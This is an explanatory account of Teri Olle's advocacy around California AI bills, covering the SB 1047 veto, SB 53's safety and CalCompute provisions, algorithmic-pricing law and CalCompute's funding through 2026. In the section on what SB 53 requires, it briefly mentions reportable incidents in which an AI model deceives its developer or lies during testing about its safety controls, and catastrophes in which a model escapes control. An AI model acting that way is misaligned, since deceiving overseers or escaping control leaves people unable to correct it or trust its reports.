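Newsom also said the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model "in high-risk environments" or with sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that once a dangerous model is available, the state has no way to enforce limits on how people use it. This reply is strong for terrorism, since terrorists will not obey rules on use, but weaker for areas such as hiring or medicine, where the user is normally a company that regulators can reach.

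Politics probably mattered too. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, Politico, 2024) described Newsom's close ties to technology investors and the state's reliance on their taxes. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Bay Area Democrats had opposed the bill. Newsom's spokesman rejected the idea that the governor had to be either a friend or an enemy of the industry, and noted that he had signed many other AI bills that month.

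In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024), ESCAA's statement that day, Olle said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" and that the industry wanted to keep "a hands-off regulatory environment and exponential profit margins". She also called the veto a missed opportunity to democratise access to AI.

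She claimed that 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. The figure almost certainly comes from the YouGov poll that her group's national affiliate had published earlier that month. Alexander cites another poll, whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. That poll is a fairer measure of opinion in the state.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a working group on AI safeguards whose leaders would include Li. Olle told Politico that it was "ironic" to give the job to outspoken opponents of the bill, and that she doubted the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li, who had her own AI start-up, replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people who build AI.

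Newsom's veto blocked CalCompute along with the rest of the bill, although his stated objections concerned only the safety rules. In her January 2025 commentary, Foster urged lawmakers not to let CalCompute "die on the vine".

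## Co-sponsoring SB 53 and the work that followed, 2025–2026

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, about three months after the veto. At first the bill kept only two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047 and dropped the safety tests, audits and limits on release. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, preserves the early text, which would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public cluster, and protected employees who reported grave dangers. The protections applied only at companies that had used at least $100 million worth of computing to train a single model.

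### The three sponsors

ESCAA sponsored the new bill, as did Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor.

The three sponsors and other supporters sent a joint letter about whistleblowers, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes at length. They argued that engineers will probably be the first to learn that a model is dangerous, but that their contracts may forbid them to talk about it. California already protected workers who reported a breach of the law, which covers safety hazards in most industries because a hazard usually breaks some rule. But AI companies had so few rules that an engineer might report a serious danger and have no protection because nobody had broken the law. SB 53 would protect reports of the danger itself. The committee received no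 timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The sponsors divided the public argument much as they had in 2024. At the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September, Encode's Adam Billen spoke about safety and Olle spoke about CalCompute. The Secure AI Project's contribution is harder to see because its representative only stated the group's support.

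### Olle's testimony

CalMatters' page for "Terry Olle", a misspelling of her name, lists hearings on SB 53 on 25 March, 1 July, 16 July and 11 September 2025. A second page, misspelled "Terry Oley", lists an appearance on a different bill on 1 July, so she was before committees of both chambers that day. Neither page records what she said. No committee member voted against SB 53 at the first three hearings, where the tallies were 13–0, 12–0 and 10–0, though LegiScan also records the third as 9–0.

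Olle devoted her full two minutes on 11 September to CalCompute, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She said it would address the "extreme concentration of AI compute power in few hands". Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, she said, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She pointed to New York, where Empire AI already served more than 200 researchers working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. She noted that an AI report by the Little Hoover Commission, California's independent oversight agency, had made a public cluster its top recommendation, partly because the cluster would give the state some technological independence.

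Microsoft was ahead of Stanford by 6,000 to one, according to her figures. It was unclear how much of that gap CalCompute could close, because SB 53 set no size or budget for the cluster. She was right that the idea was popular. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it the one piece "we should all agree on", and Wiener said that more than one college campus had asked to host it. Agreement was easy at that stage because the bill did not commit the state to any spending.

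### How the bill grew and then shrank

Newsom's working group published its final report, which favoured a "trust, but verify" approach, on 17 June 2025. Olle had expected little of the group, but its recommendations became the core of the bill she was sponsoring. By 8 July Wiener had amended the bill to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the 16 July hearing. The committee then added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, and exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

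Wiener narrowed the bill again before the final votes. Billen told the committee that the last amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Staff listed the changes in a second analysis for 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
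| Developers below that revenue | Exempt | Basic report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
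| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The lower casualty figure and the duties on smaller developers made the bill stricter, but most of the other changes weakened it. Losing the audits probably matters most. Without them, the state learns about a company's safety work mainly from the company itself and from employees willing to come forward. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, it fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%.

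### What the law requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to reduce the risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

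The law requires a company to follow the framework it has published and forbids it to mislead the public about whether it does, but sets no standard for how good the framework must be. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it therefore complies. SB 1047 would have gone further and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Every developer the law covers must publish a report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include some in which a model deceives its developer. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* gives the example of a system that lies during routine testing about how well its safety controls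 are working. The state's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027.

### The case against SB 53

SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047 had. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it.

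At the September hearing, the lobbyists mostly left their objections to written letters. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, raised more objections aloud than they did. She asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation, and whether people who meant harm would obey the law, especially if their revenue kept them "under the radar".

Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke far harsher rules, and that the companies had already promised to take these safety steps. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue", but said that few laboratories could afford to train models this large. That reply holds for the leading companies but is weaker for smaller developers, whose duties are light, and for dangerous models that the law does not cover because they were trained below its computing threshold.

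Olle took up the innovation argument after the Assembly vote. In Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), she said that such guardrails "don't stifle innovation—they fuel it", and accused "tech titans" of fearmongering to delay any accountability. She appealed to history but cited no particular case. Billen made a better argument, familiar from 2024, that the law would hold companies to their own promises. If so, it should place little burden on responsible developers. It would also change little at those companies unless one of them tried to break a promise, in which case it would be useful to be able to enforce it.

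The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Algorithmic pricing and self-preferencing

Throughout 2025 Olle also campaigned for AB 325, a bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry on price fixing by algorithm. ESCAA co-sponsored the bill, and Olle presented it and SB 53 as a pair. In an April statement from Economic Security California Action, she said wealthy corporations should not be allowed to "rig prices with secret algorithms".

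Suppose three landlords own most of the flats in a neighbourhood and each would charge $2,000 a month if they competed for tenants. All three give their rents and vacancies to the same software company, and its program recommends $2,200 to each. Each landlord can accept, expecting the other two to do the same. Rents rise as they would under a secret deal, but the landlords have never spoken to one another. This makes it hard to bring a case under the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law, because a plaintiff has to show that competitors agreed to act together.

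CalMatters lists Olle at hearings on AB 325 on 8 April, 1 May and 1 July 2025. On 8 April she also appeared at hearings on SB 763, which proposed heavier penalties under the Cartwright Act, and on a bill about civil penalties for injuries to children. She was probably not a main witness on AB 325 in the Senate. In a CalMatters transcript, Aguiar-Curry introduces two antitrust specialists as joining her: Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project and a former acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

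The bill passed the Senate Appropriations Committee on a party-line vote of 5 to 2, according to Economic Security California Action, and Newsom signed it on 6 October 2025. The law bars companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case into court. In its press releases, ESCAA described the bill as "banning software" that lets corporations inflate prices, but the law is narrower than that and still allows a shop to use its own program to set its own prices.

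Olle continued this work in 2026 with SB 1074, a bill on self-preferencing, which is when a company that runs a marketplace, search engine or app store favours its own products there over those of its rivals. She appeared at hearings on the bill on 14 April, when ESCAA published her statement on the importance of protecting competition, and on 20 April. Her organisation has also taken part in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that pressed California's attorney general to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

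### CalCompute without a budget

When Newsom signed SB 53, Olle spoke as if CalCompute, the public computing cluster, were on its way. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) quotes her saying that "we have an investment in the computing power" for innovations that serve the public. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), she said that CalCompute would democratise access to AI infrastructure and arrived "not a moment too soon".

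The law contained no such investment. Its section on CalCompute takes effect "only upon an appropriation" by the legislature, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Even then, the state would first get a plan from a consortium of 14 unpaid members, eight from academia and the technology field, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups. The consortium would report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and who could use it, and would then dissolve.

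CalCompute received no state funding in 2026. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, which was to house the consortium, none of them CalCompute. The state left the project out of its budget during a review that month, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). In June, while the public project had no funds, Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's AI assistant at half price.

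The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explains that officials could not appoint the consortium without an appropriation. Volunteers formed one instead. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that an independent group already working with the agency had organised it with the agency's blessing. That group is almost certainly the UC CalCompute Coalition, made up of University of California students, alumni and faculty, because the consortium's page is on the coalition's website. The coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* lists Economic Security Project, Encode and Secure AI as partners, so SB 53's sponsors or their affiliates still appear to support the project.

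The volunteer consortium includes researchers from seven California universities. It had not reported by 1 December 2026 but planned to by 1 January 2027, the date in the law. It intends to identify what computing power California's institutions already have, who still needs more and how they could share it. Its findings may be useful, but they will not bring the law's CalCompute provisions into effect, and the officials named in the law did not appoint its members.

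In September 2026, Newsom ordered new proposals on AI safety and signed a law on certifying independent organisations to check AI models, as the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records. The Government Operations Agency's report, dated 16 November, recommends that the state build CalCompute and pay for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to those organisations. Companies could not threaten to withhold a compulsory surcharge, so it would give them less influence than the donations that had worried the Future of Life Institute in 2024. CalCompute's income would still depend on how much testing the industry bought.

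The agency also sees CalCompute's main purpose as letting independent researchers test advanced models and look for security risks, whereas Olle had spoken mostly of giving start-ups and academics access to the cluster. Romo supports the testing but called it "such a small aspect" of what communities need. The new emphasis may still help the project, because AI safety had become a more urgent subject in Sacramento than access to computing.

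The wider proposals would restore some of what Wiener had given up. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists among them independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power for the state to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.
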